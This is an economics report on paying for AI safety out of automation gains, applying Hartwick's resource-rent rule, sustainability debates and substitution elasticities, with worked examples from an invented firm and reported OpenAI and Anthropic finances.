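# Paying for AI safety out of the gains from automation, and whether safety can be exchanged for other capital

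## The income from automation and the work it might pay for

In the simplest proposal to pay for AI safety out of the gains from automation, an AI company puts one cent of every dollar it takes from customers into research and institutions that keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Economists, AI laboratories and campaigners favour different versions, which vary in who pays, out of what income and for how long, but their reasoning is much the same. AI systems create new income by doing work that people used to do or that nobody did. They also bring a risk of accidents, misuse and loss of human control, so part of the income should go towards lowering that risk.

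Economists use the term "investment rule" for a standing arrangement to put a set share of a given income into a given kind of capital. The safety share is the part that goes to safety, and it means little unless the income is specified. In a year when a company makes no profit, one per cent of its profit is zero, but one per cent of its revenue may still be a large sum.

### Revenue, profit, rent and automation gains

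Tallis, an invented firm, sells an AI system that processes invoices. It has annual revenue of $100 million and spends $55 million on computing power and $20 million on staff, which leaves a profit of $25 million. The owners have $200 million in the business and could earn 8 per cent on it elsewhere at similar risk, so they need $16 million of the profit to keep their money in Tallis. The remaining $9 million is economic rent, which is income above what keeps an asset or a firm in its present use. In principle, a government could take all $9 million and Tallis would carry on as before, but if it took more, the owners would eventually move their money.

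The economy's gain has to be calculated separately. Tallis's customers used to pay clerks $180 million for the same work, so they now save $80 million. The clerks earn $150 million in their new jobs, so they are $30 million worse off. Tallis's computing supplier charges $55 million for a service that costs it $40 million to provide, including a normal return, so it earns $15 million in rent. Adding the customers' savings to the rents of Tallis and its supplier, then subtracting the clerks' loss, gives automation gains of $74 million.

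| Total to which the rule applies | Amount | A 10 per cent safety share raises |
|---|---|---|
| Tallis's revenue | $100 million | $10 million |
| Tallis's profit | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| Tallis's economic rent | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| Automation gains | $74 million | $7.4 million |

The proposal is about the figure in the last line, which can't be calculated from a company's accounts. If the clerks had found no work, Tallis's accounts would be the same, but the $74 million gain would have been a $76 million loss.

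Suppose Tallis spends another $40 million on training a better model, which turns its profit into a loss of $15 million. Under a rule tied to profit, it pays nothing that year. Under a rule tied to revenue, it still pays $10 million and its loss grows to $25 million, so it has to raise prices, find new investors or cut something, conceivably its own safety staff. There is still a decent argument for the revenue rule. The hazard (the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet) does not depend on whether a firm is profitable, and it may rise in the same year that the firm spends heavily on a more powerful model. Revenue is also harder to reduce through accounting than profit. But the revenue rule ignores profit margins, so a reseller that keeps three cents of each dollar pays as much as a firm of equal revenue that keeps sixty.

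### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

The two best-known AI developers are both in Tallis's second situation. The most reliable figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cover 2025. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, took them from audited accounts he had seen, which he writes were independently verified by the Financial Times. The only figures for the third quarter of 2026 are unaudited. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) took them from press reports based on a presentation to investors.

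Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in late 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated October 26, and an amended version added third-quarter results a week later. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and the quarterly ones from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. US rules require audited annual statements in a prospectus but allow unaudited interim quarters, so the 2025 figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones.

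| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Source and audit status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | Zitron; audited accounts, not published by the company |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $10.9 billion | PYMNTS; press reports, unaudited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Financial Express; prospectus, annual statements subject to audit |
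| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $0.57 billion | Nolan; amended prospectus, no audit required |

A larger figure has also been reported for OpenAI, $50 billion in "annualized revenue" at the end of November 2026. It comes from unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, though a source had given Reuters the same figure for September. The metric adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Four quarters like the third would bring in only $40 billion. Growth during the quarter may explain part of the gap, but a levy would need to be based on revenue that a firm has already booked.

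Profit is harder still to define. In its third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, but an adjusted operating margin of plus 15 per cent, or roughly $2.5 billion, excluding stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, flatly calls the company profitable and cites cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. One per cent of third-quarter revenue would be $170 million, while one per cent of profit would be about $25 million on the adjusted measure and zero on the operating and net measures.

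A loss also doesn't prove that there is no rent. Much of Anthropic's net loss comes from convertible notes, a kind of debt that later turns into shares. According to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, backers such as Amazon and Google lent the company billions in this form. When its valuation soared, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase in what it owed as a loss. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* puts these adjustments at $94 billion over the first nine months of 2026. On paper, that loss is a gain for the noteholders. Investors are paying now for rents they expect later, and they may be wrong.

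### Where the gains may end up

Developers pass much of the money on to their suppliers. Zitron reports that OpenAI incurred $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025, more than its entire revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion of the $16.3 billion it earned in the first half of 2026, about 55%, on computing and infrastructure. Some of this money pays for electricity, buildings and wages, and some is rent for cloud companies and chip makers, like the $15 million that Tallis's supplier keeps, but the buyer's accounts do not show the split. These payments look likely to grow, since Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

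Customers get part of the gains from automation through lower prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A firm that uses Claude may keep its savings as profit, but if its rivals use the same tools, competition will probably force it to pass the savings on to consumers, and no company's accounts will record them.

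How much workers would receive is the most uncertain part. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory for AI that could do nearly all work. In its simplest case, machines can do everything a worker does, and output is the sum of what machines and workers contribute. If workers contribute 100 and machines 10, labour's share of income is 91 per cent. If the machines' contribution rises to 900, labour's share falls to 10 per cent, though nobody's pay has changed. If machines are close but imperfect replacements for workers, pay rises quickly, because abundant machines make the remaining human contribution more valuable.

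In another of their models, wages can fall because better robots draw capital away from the equipment people work with. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that still employs people, wages rise only when the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots.

The owners of land, energy and minerals might gain the most from automation. Trammell and Korinek show that if production needs a resource that is in fixed supply and hard to replace with machines, that resource's share of income approaches 100 per cent as machines multiply. They do not expect such a hard limit to bind in the foreseeable future, since natural resources now earn less than 5 per cent of income. Still, a rule that covers only AI developers could miss most of the gains, and who receives them may change over time.

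### Safety capacity as a stock

The money would go into safety capacity, which is the stock of knowledge, people, tools, computing power and institutions that make serious harm from AI less likely or less damaging. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, adds to the knowledge. Evaluation adds tests of what a model can and will do, to be run before people rely on it. Security work protects trained models from theft and keeps them within the limits their operators have set. Oversight bodies need staff who understand the test results, and the legal power to act on them.

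Treating all this as a stock means separating what exists from what a society spends in a given year. The bookkeeping is the one that economists use for machines:

next year's stock = (1 − d) × this year's stock + this year's investment

Here d is the fraction that decays. With a stock of 100 and a decay of 20 per cent a year, it takes an investment of 20 just to stand still. An investment of 30 a year lifts the stock towards 150, where decay eats up the whole 30 and growth stops. (The numbers are for illustration; nobody has a good estimate of d.)

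Safety capital plausibly decays. Researchers leave for other jobs, and a team that took years to build can break up in months. A test stops being useful once every new model passes it or its questions leak into training data. Tools for inspecting one design of model may fail on the next. Much of this decay comes from capability research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, so the decay rate d is likely to be higher when AI advances quickly. A mathematical proof remains valid, although it may stop applying to the systems in use.

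Describing the stock of safety with a single number oversimplifies it a little, because its parts are not interchangeable. Two hundred evaluators without access to a model cannot replace twenty who have it, and a country cannot meaningfully add its laws to its computer chips. The idea of a stock is still useful, mainly because it shows that one large payment followed by neglect leaves little of lasting value.

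### Why firms would not pay enough by themselves

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic's prospectus lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors and states that these could expose the company to product liability and reputational harm. Shareholders would bear those two losses, but the rest of the damage would fall on other people, and a firm that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it. Much of safety capacity is also a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and that nobody can easily keep others from benefiting. If one laboratory publishes a method for detecting deception in AI systems, its rivals can use it for free, and people who aren't customers of any laboratory are safer too. Each firm therefore has a reason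 to wait for somebody else to pay, and competition strengthens that reason. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow the pace of development only if the whole industry does.

### Compensation and conversion

Whether a safety share is worth its cost depends on how well other things can substitute for safety. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. A café that blends Brazilian and Colombian beans will switch readily when one becomes more expensive. If the price of Brazilian beans rises by 10 per cent relative to Colombian beans and the café cuts its ratio of Brazilian to Colombian by 30 per cent, the elasticity is about 3. For coffee and milk in a latte, the elasticity is close to zero, because the recipe hardly changes even when milk becomes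 much more expensive.

The elasticity of substitution matters most when one input grows and the other does not. In the standard formula, if two inputs have equal weight and there is one unit of each, output is 1. If the first input then grows to 100 units and the second stays the same, output rises to 50.5 if the inputs are perfect substitutes, to 10 if the elasticity is 1, and to 1.98 if it is one half. With an elasticity of one half, output can't exceed 2 however much the first input grows. Trammell and Korinek note that the elasticity between machines and human labour is no higher than 1 today, and much of their analysis examines what happens if AI raises it above 1.

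People who ask whether money can replace safety may be asking about either compensation or conversion. Compensation means making up for less safety with more of other goods, so that people are no worse off. Whether this is possible depends on what people value. Conversion means turning money, computing power or workers from other uses into safety capacity, or back again. Whether a society can do this, and how much it loses in the process, depends on what its people are able to make.

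The residents of a town below an old dam might accept the danger in return for higher wages and cheaper houses, which would be compensation. Or the town might pay for engineers and concrete to strengthen the dam, which would be conversion. Either can fail without the other. There may be plenty of engineers but no sum that would persuade the residents to accept the risk. Or the residents may be willing to pay almost any price for a stronger dam, but the country has no engineers to build it.

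An investment rule for AI safety depends on how easily wealth can compensate for missing safety and how easily it can be converted into safety later. If compensation is easy, the case for a large safety share weakens, because growth itself leaves people well off. A society can also wait and buy safety when it sees the danger more clearly, provided conversion is easy. Such a rule is hardest to design when neither works well, because a large fund that arrives late will buy little protection and the extra wealth will not make up for what is missing.

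## The rule of investing resource rents, and how far it carries over to AI

Countries that depend on oil income faced a similar problem long before AI. Every barrel they sell leaves less in the ground, so a government that spends all the income is partly using up wealth that later generations could have had. Hartwick (1977), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, proposed that society invest all the rent from an exhaustible resource in produced capital, such as machines and buildings, and consume the rest of its income. If it does, consumption need not fall even as the resource runs down.

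The underlying model comes from *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (Solow, 1973), a working paper published in a journal in 1974. In the model, machines can replace raw materials well enough that using up the resource does not harm later generations.

### How the rule works

The economy in the model makes a single product from capital, K, and a flow of raw material, R, which it takes from a fixed stock:

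Y = K^α × R^β

Y is a year's output. The exponents α and β measure how strongly output responds to each input. If β is 0.1, for example, using 1 per cent more raw material raises output by about 0.1 per cent. In the model, extraction costs nothing, machines never wear out and the population is constant.

In a competitive market, the price of a unit of raw material equals what the last unit adds to output, which is βY/R. Since extraction is free, the whole price is rent, and the total rent on R units is βY. Under the rule, people therefore invest βY a year and consume the remaining (1 − β)Y.

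The next step needs the Hotelling condition, which describes when the owners of a resource are content to sell it gradually. An owner can sell a barrel of oil today and buy machines with the money, or leave the barrel in the ground and sell it later. Neither choice beats the other only if the price of oil rises at the rate that machines earn, which is αY/K. Because the price is βY/R, it grows at the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of extraction. So:

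growth of Y − growth of R = αY/K

The production function supplies another equation. Output grows by α times the growth of capital plus β times the growth of extraction, and under the rule capital grows at the rate βY/K. So:

growth of Y = α × βY/K + β × growth of R = β × (αY/K + growth of R)

By the Hotelling condition, the expression in brackets equals the growth rate of Y, so output growth equals β times itself. Since β is less than 1, growth must be zero, and both output and consumption stay constant.

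Suppose that α is 0.3, β is 0.1 and output is 100. The rent is 10, so the economy invests 10 and consumes 90 every year. If it starts with 300 units of capital and extracts 100 units of raw material in the first year (in units chosen to fit), it develops as follows:

| Year | Capital | Extraction | Price of raw material | Return on capital | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 0.10 | 10% | 90 |
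| 30 | 600 | 12.5 | 0.80 | 5% | 90 |
| 60 | 900 | 3.7 | 2.70 | 3.3% | 90 |

Capital doubles in 30 years, and the economy then needs only an eighth as much raw material each year. The price has also risen eightfold, so the smaller quantity still earns a rent of 10. Extraction over all future years adds up to 1,500 units, a stock that would run out in 15 years at the initial rate but lasts forever under the rule because extraction keeps falling.

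This works only if α is larger than β. To keep output constant, extraction has to fall as capital grows, in proportion to 1/K^(α/β). In the example, α/β is 3, so extraction shrinks roughly like the series 1, 1/8, 1/27, which has a finite sum. If α were 0.1, the same as β, extraction would shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3. The sum of that series grows without limit, and the 1,500 units would run out in the twentieth year. The formula also has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With a lower elasticity, no amount of capital could keep consumption constant forever.

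### What the rule takes for granted

Hartwick's rule determines how much of the rent to invest, but not how much consumption a society can sustain. Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002), in *The Hartwick Rule*, show that a society can follow the rule for years while consuming too much. If people in the example extracted 259 units in the first year instead of 100, output would be 110, rent 11 and consumption 99. They could invest all 11 every year, as the rule requires, and still exhaust the stock in the ninth year, when output would drop to zero.

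In that case the resource owners have also made a mistake, because anyone who had kept some of the resource could have sold it later at a far higher price. Asheim and colleagues therefore construct a more elaborate case in which no owner could gain by selling earlier or later, but consumption is still too high to last. They also find the reverse, a society whose net investment is negative for a while although its consumption is sustainable. Today's price of a resource depends on how people will live in the distant future, so we can't tell whether a society is saving enough from a few years of accounts at today's prices. The rule guarantees constant consumption only if people follow it forever, and that has to be physically possible.

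Hartwick (1976), in the working-paper version of his note, limits the result to efficient paths, on which nobody could consume more at one time without somebody consuming less at another. The other assumptions are also strong. If machines wore out at 5 per cent a year, the economy in the example would lose 15 units of capital in the first year and add only 10. It could replace the worn machines before investing the rent, but at 600 units of capital the replacements would take 30 a year out of an output of 100. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) found that a constant rate of decay undermines the whole result. Population growth is also a problem, because constant total consumption of 90 leaves half as much for each person once the population has doubled.

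Of the rule's assumptions, constant technology fits AI worst. In an earlier version of the 2002 paper, Asheim and Buchholz state that the rule does not apply without it. In principle, the rule could be repaired by counting knowledge, or even the passing of time, as another kind of capital, but then somebody has to put a price on it.

### Translating the rule for AI

No published work appears to apply Hartwick's rule to AI safety. Economists have studied AI rents as a source of basic income and asked when automation can pay for itself, and essayists have compared AI with oil, but none of them uses Hartwick's reasoning to argue for a safety share. The translation in this table is therefore an analogy made for this report.

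| Hartwick's model | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustible resource | Whatever automation uses up | It is unclear what that is |
| Resource rent | Rents of AI developers and their suppliers, or automation gains more broadly | AI rents come largely from market power |
| Produced capital | Safety capacity | It decays and has no market price |
| Constant consumption | A hazard that does not rise | A hazard is a probability, not a steady flow |
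| Owners who decide how fast to sell | None | Nobody profits from holding the resource back |

In Hartwick's model, investment replaces a resource that is being depleted, such as oil, so applying the rule to AI requires identifying what is being depleted. It might be the wage income of displaced workers, people's ability to oversee AI, or the time left before AI systems become dangerous.

Lost wages are the easiest to price. A wage is a flow of income from a stock of skill, which economists can value at the wages it is likely to earn. When customers of Tallis, the invented invoicing firm, replaced their clerks, the clerks' pay fell by $30 million a year. Over 20 years, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, that loss has a present value of about $370 million. Automation took away the buyers for the clerks' skill without using it up, since they can still process invoices.

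Labour income may not shrink. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model AI as "artificial labour", which does people's work but can be accumulated like machines. Adding more of it raises total labour income if the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labour is below 1 divided by physical capital's share of income, and lowers it if the elasticity is above that. If physical capital earns a third of income, the threshold is 3.

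Where workers do lose income, investment can restore it through retraining or through shares whose dividends replace the wages. Lost wages therefore fit Hartwick's model fairly well. But neither investment makes AI safer, so lost wages are a reason for a fund for workers rather than a safety share.

People's ability to oversee AI is a more promising candidate because it is part of safety capacity. It is a stock of skill and experience that can run down through disuse. A programmer who lets an AI system write and check all her code will probably get worse at spotting its mistakes. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a similar loss of skill, though in work generally and not in oversight. In the model, AI help makes workers better off at any given skill level, but it can also leave more of them at the lower level.

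In an invented example, AI raises the welfare of skilled workers from 10 to 11 and that of unskilled workers from 4 to 6. If AI also reduces the skilled group from 80 per cent of workers to 40 per cent, average welfare falls from 8.8 to 8, although it rises within each group. The paper proves that such a fall can happen under certain conditions, but doesn't measure one.

The general form of Hartwick's rule requires the value of all gains and losses in capital to add up to zero, so each kind of capital needs a price. Oversight ability has no proper price, since most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Suppose a country builds data centres worth $100 billion and loses four units of oversight ability. It has invested more than enough if a unit is worth $10 billion, but it is running down its wealth if a unit is worth $30 billion, and nobody can look up the correct value.

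Training and practice can rebuild the ability to oversee AI, though slowly. Investment has to replace both the skills lost through disuse and those that new models make obsolete.

Time can't be replenished, but it differs from the exhaustible resource in Hartwick's rule. It passes whether or not anyone earns an income from it, and capability research can bring the danger closer. Nobody knows how much time is left, whereas Hartwick's society knows the size of its stock. If that society believed it had 1,500 units but really had 750, it would run out in the thirteenth year despite following the rule perfectly.

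Time has no market price either, although one could ask what a society would pay for a year's delay. Money can't bring back a lost year; at best, it can be used to persuade developers to slow down or to help safety researchers get more done in the years that remain. It seems more sensible to treat time as the deadline for building safety capacity than as the stock that safety capacity replaces. That leaves oversight ability as the best of the three candidates.

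### Where the analogy breaks

A country should save some of its oil income because that income eventually ends, and a government that spends this year's oil rent has lost it for good. AI income has been growing, so a government that misses a year of AI rent can reasonably expect a larger one next year. The urgency of investing in safety therefore has to come from the hazard rather than from the income running out.

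AI rent also differs from oil rent in that it depends largely on how few rivals a developer has, whereas oil earns rent even in a competitive market because its supply is limited. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models a basic income funded by AI profits. Rents are larger when a small group of firms controls most advanced systems, and intense price competition reduces them. A safety rule based on rent would therefore raise the least money when developers compete hardest, which may also be when they are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

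Another difference is that the work that earns AI income can also increase the danger, whereas extracting oil in Hartwick's model only depletes the oil. An AI company that followed Hartwick's rule literally would invest its rents in produced capital, mostly chips and data centres, which would probably speed up the research that creates the danger. Clancy's *When Technology Goes Bad* describes models by the economist Charles Jones in which the same technology brings both growth and the risk of losing everything. If the value of extra goods falls quickly enough as people get richer, society in these models eventually gives up growth altogether to avoid that risk, which is absent from Hartwick's model.

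Hartwick's model also has no catastrophes. A society that skips its investment in the first year has 300 units of capital the next year instead of 310, and it can recover by consuming slightly less from then on. But a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe adds up to almost 10 per cent over ten years, and a generous safety budget in year eleven cannot undo a catastrophe in year six.

The most damaging difference for an investment rule is that AI rent doesn't measure the loss that needs replacing. Hartwick could tell society to invest exactly the rent because, in his model, the rent equals the loss. The price of a barrel equals what the barrel would have added to output, so a country that invests the price has put back what it took out. Tallis, however, earns $9 million in rent because of its position in the market for invoice processing, and it would earn the same whether its system was harmless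 or about to cause a disaster. It still makes sense to set aside part of the income from AI to replace what earning it destroys, but Hartwick's justification for setting aside exactly the rent doesn't carry over.

### Oil income and the institutions that spend it

Drago's essay *The Intelligence Curse* compares AI with oil for a different reason. He has since replaced it with a longer series of the same name, which makes much the same argument. Governments build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay taxes. A state that lives off oil has less reason to build them, and countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty. Economists call this the resource curse. The essays predict something similar, and probably worse, once AI can do most people's work, because governments and companies will no longer need people for their income. Oil states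 have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out or the world stops buying it. Drago expects no such pressure with AI, because it keeps improving and doesn't run out.

If he is right, AI rents may weaken the institutions that are supposed to invest them. A safety share needs a government that can collect money from AI companies, spend it competently and occasionally order one of them to stop. When those companies provide most of the government's revenue, every such order also reduces that revenue.

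The prediction concerns a future economy, and today's tax revenues are still far from what it describes. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, taxes on all companies made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. AI developers that report losses presumably pay little company tax. Carvalho (2025) nevertheless argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political and economic dangers.

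Oil has harmed many of the countries that discovered it, but not all of them, so the word "curse" is too strong. The essays cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. They also cite Eibl and Hertog, who compared two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, that both had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Much evidently depends on who controls the money and whom they need to please. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share more of it when they face a credible threat of revolt.

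Norway is the usual example of a country that has invested its resource income successfully. Its oil fund is now worth roughly $2 trillion, according to a Hoover Institution essay. But The Intelligence Curse quotes the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that before anyone found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. Income from AI is already arriving, while the public bodies that could spend it on safety are still new or don't exist. Even in Norway, politicians argue about which companies the fund should avoid and how it should vote its shares.

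Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to create a permanent fund for part of its oil income, and the fund paid residents their first dividend in 1982. *Hartwick's Rule* (2026), a wiki entry written by a language model, gives these dates and notes that Alaska's politicians developed the idea independently of Hartwick. A yearly dividend gives residents a personal reason to defend the fund. A safety fund would lack this advantage because people receive no payment when it prevents a disaster. But a dividend also gives voters a reason to prefer cash to investment. Hartwick's rule requires only that society invest the rent, and leaves open whether anyone receives a dividend from the returns.

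A saving rule can also lapse. According to the wiki entry, the Canadian province of Alberta set out in the mid-1970s to save 30 per cent of its oil and gas revenue, halved the share in 1983 and stopped paying in when oil prices crashed in 1987. The Hoover essay describes how the US Congress planned a large pension reserve in the Social Security Act of 1935 and largely abandoned the plan within four years. Canada's national pension fund has lasted better, perhaps because changing its rules requires broad agreement between the provinces and the federal government.

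The Hoover essay makes a further objection to treating AI like oil, in response to a bill that would give the US government half the shares of leading AI companies. Oil stays in the ground whatever the tax rate, but AI income depends on firms continuing to innovate, so taking too much may shrink that income. This is a fair warning about high rates but a weak objection to a share of one or two per cent. It does raise the question of how much a society could divert before automation slowed down.

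### How much automation could spare

Edhan and Hellman offer a way to think about this in a draft dated October 6, 2026, although they don't discuss safety spending. They ask when automation can finance itself. Continued automation needs investment in upkeep, more artificial labour and the automation of further tasks. Before a point they call breakaway, some of the money has to come from workers' savings. After it, what owners save out of the income from machines and artificial labour is enough. The breakaway surplus is those savings minus the investment needed.

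Suppose an economy has an output of 100, with 35 going to the owners of machines, 25 to the owners of artificial labour and 40 to workers. If the owners save 40 per cent of their combined income of 60, they save 24. If continued automation needs an investment of 20, the government could divert the remaining 4, or 4 per cent of output, to safety without slowing automation, even if workers saved nothing. Workers who saved a tenth of their wages would add another 4, but this amount would shrink if automation reduced wages.

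A surplus in one year does not guarantee one in the next. Edhan and Hellman prove that an economy can keep its surplus at or above a chosen level only if, whenever the surplus falls to that level, the economy's next movement does not reduce it further. In the simplest version of their model, the cost of automating a further slice of tasks is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. When that share falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, automating a slice of the same size costs five times as much.

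In the invented economy, suppose that 16 of the 20 units of investment pay for upkeep and 4 for automating new tasks. Later, the same advance in automation costs 20, so the investment needed rises to 36. Wages have fallen to 5 of the 100 units of income, and owners receive the other 95, of which they save 38. The surplus has dropped to 2, so diverting 4 a year, which was affordable at first, now holds automation back. Growing output could make up the difference, as could slower automation, which the model allows as fewer tasks remain.

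The model contains no estimates of these quantities and assumes that the owners of each kind of income save a fixed fraction of it. It also describes a whole economy, not a single company with access to investors' money. It shows how one might calculate a limit but gives no figure for the safety share.

The surplus limits only what a levy can take from money that owners would otherwise have saved. In the first version of the invented economy, owners also consume 36 units a year, so a levy that somehow fell entirely on that consumption could raise far more than 4 without reducing investment in automation. Exceeding the limit is not necessarily a mistake, because if each advance in automation adds to the hazard, a safety levy of 6 that delays the next advance may make people safer through both the delay and the research it pays for.

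## Whether more wealth can make up for less safety

A safety levy that slows automation leaves people poorer than they could have been, but safer if the government spends the money well. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how far wealth can make up for less safety.

Environmental economists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether other capital can make up for lost forests or a less stable climate. *Weak and Strong Sustainability in the SEEA* (Dietz and Neumayer, 2006) describes the two sides. Both sides divide a society's wealth into produced, natural, human and social capital, and call development sustainable if it preserves the capacity to keep people at least as well off forever.

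Under weak sustainability, only the total stock of capital matters. A country may cut down a forest if it builds enough factories or schools to keep its net investment in all capital from being persistently negative. Hartwick's rule is an early version of this idea. Supporters of strong sustainability hold that natural capital, or at least some of it, has no substitute, so a society must preserve it whatever else it builds.

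Applied to AI, weak sustainability would allow a country to reduce its safety capacity if the data centres and medicines it gained were worth more. Strong sustainability would require it to keep some level of safety capacity, whatever it could gain by giving that up. According to Dietz and Neumayer, the weak view is valid only if natural resources are superabundant, if the elasticity of substitution between them and produced capital is at least 1, or if technology raises the productivity of the remaining resources faster than people deplete them. Safety capacity is not superabundant. Technology might help, since AI tools could let a smaller safety staff do more, but the same progress makes the systems they study harder to control.

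### Critical capital

Dietz and Neumayer distinguish four functions of nature. It supplies raw materials, absorbs waste, offers pleasant surroundings and keeps people alive through, for example, breathable air and a stable climate. Produced capital has often replaced raw materials, but they consider basic life support almost certainly irreplaceable. The parts of nature that a society has to keep are called critical natural capital, and *A framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital*, by Ekins, Simon and colleagues, offers a method for identifying them. Dietz and Neumayer would count natural capital as critical if nothing, including other natural capital, can replace it, or if losing it would be irreversible, enormously costly or unethical.

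Most safety capacity does not meet this standard. If a laboratory loses its best team of evaluators, it can hire and train another, though this may take years. Published research survives the closure of the institute that produced it. A stolen AI model is a harder case because nobody can undo the theft, but better defences may still limit the damage.

The ability to notice that an AI system is going badly wrong and stop it is the best candidate for a kind of safety that wealth can't replace. Other kinds of safety capacity depend on it, much as farms depend on a stable climate. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if nobody can switch the system off. People who lose control of a system more capable than themselves may also never regain it. Tallis's invoicing software needs hardly any of this ability, but a country needs enough for the most dangerous system in use. Having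 twice that amount may add little.

Calling something critical does not prove that it is. Dietz and Neumayer concede that science can refute neither weak nor strong sustainability, because both depend on claims about the distant future.

### Substitution in a formula

The elasticity of substitution makes the disagreement more precise. Let C be ordinary goods and S be safety, both equal to 1 at the start. With equal weights and an elasticity of σ, the standard formula for wellbeing is:

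W = [½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × S^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At an elasticity of exactly 1, this becomes W = √(C × S).

Suppose that safety falls by half. At an elasticity of 2, wellbeing stays the same if √C + √S still equals 2. The square root of 0.5 is 0.71, so √C has to be 1.29 and C about 1.67. At an elasticity of 1, C has to double. At an elasticity of one half, 1/C + 1/S has to stay at 2. Halving safety raises 1/S to 2, so 1/C would have to be zero, and no finite amount of goods is enough. The table repeats the calculation for other losses. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the elasticity between wealth and AI safety.

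| Safety falls from 1 to | Goods needed, elasticity 2 | Goods needed, elasticity 1 | Goods needed, elasticity ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.00 | no amount |
| 0 | 4.00 | no amount | no amount |

If people lose a tenth of their safety, the extra wealth needed to make up for it hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution between safety and wealth. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether any amount of money could make up for a large loss of safety from seeing people accept slightly less safety for slightly more money.

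The last row shows what happens when safety disappears altogether. Dasgupta and Heal (1980), in *Production with Exhaustible Resources*, ask a similar question about raw materials. A resource that will run out is a problem only if it is essential for making what people consume. In the constant-elasticity case, whether it is essential depends on how easily capital replaces it. If the elasticity is above 1, the resource is inessential and consumption can stay constant forever, a finding that Sinn (1981) credits to Solow and Stiglitz. If the elasticity is below 1, the resource is essential and consumption must eventually fall towards zero. For example, with equal weights and an elasticity of one half, output can't exceed twice the resource used, so a stock of 1,500 units never yields more than 3,000 in total, however many machines people build.

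At an elasticity of exactly 1, as in Hartwick's model, consumption can last forever if capital matters more to production than the resource does. Dasgupta and Heal warn that it is hard in practice to tell whether a resource is essential. This is even harder to tell for safety, partly because other capital may be able to replace it only down to a certain level.

In work on environmental services, Quaas and co-authors add such a minimum, called a subsistence requirement, to the constant-elasticity formula. If people need at least 0.4 units of safety, only the amount above 0.4 enters the formula. At an elasticity of 2, they would need 2.13 units of goods to make up for a halving of safety, compared with 1.67 without the minimum. No amount of goods would compensate them if safety fell below 0.4. A society with these preferences would act as weak sustainability recommends while it was fairly safe,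 and as strong sustainability recommends when safety was near the minimum.

### The price of a risk to life

The formula is poorly suited to safety because it treats a loss of safety as making every year a little worse, as dirtier air does. A higher risk of catastrophe may leave daily life unchanged until everyone dies. Expected welfare is a more accurate measure, calculated as the probability of surviving multiplied by the value of life for those who survive.

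In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones uses this approach to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept for growth. He starts from what Americans seem willing to pay for their own safety. A common estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 per year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

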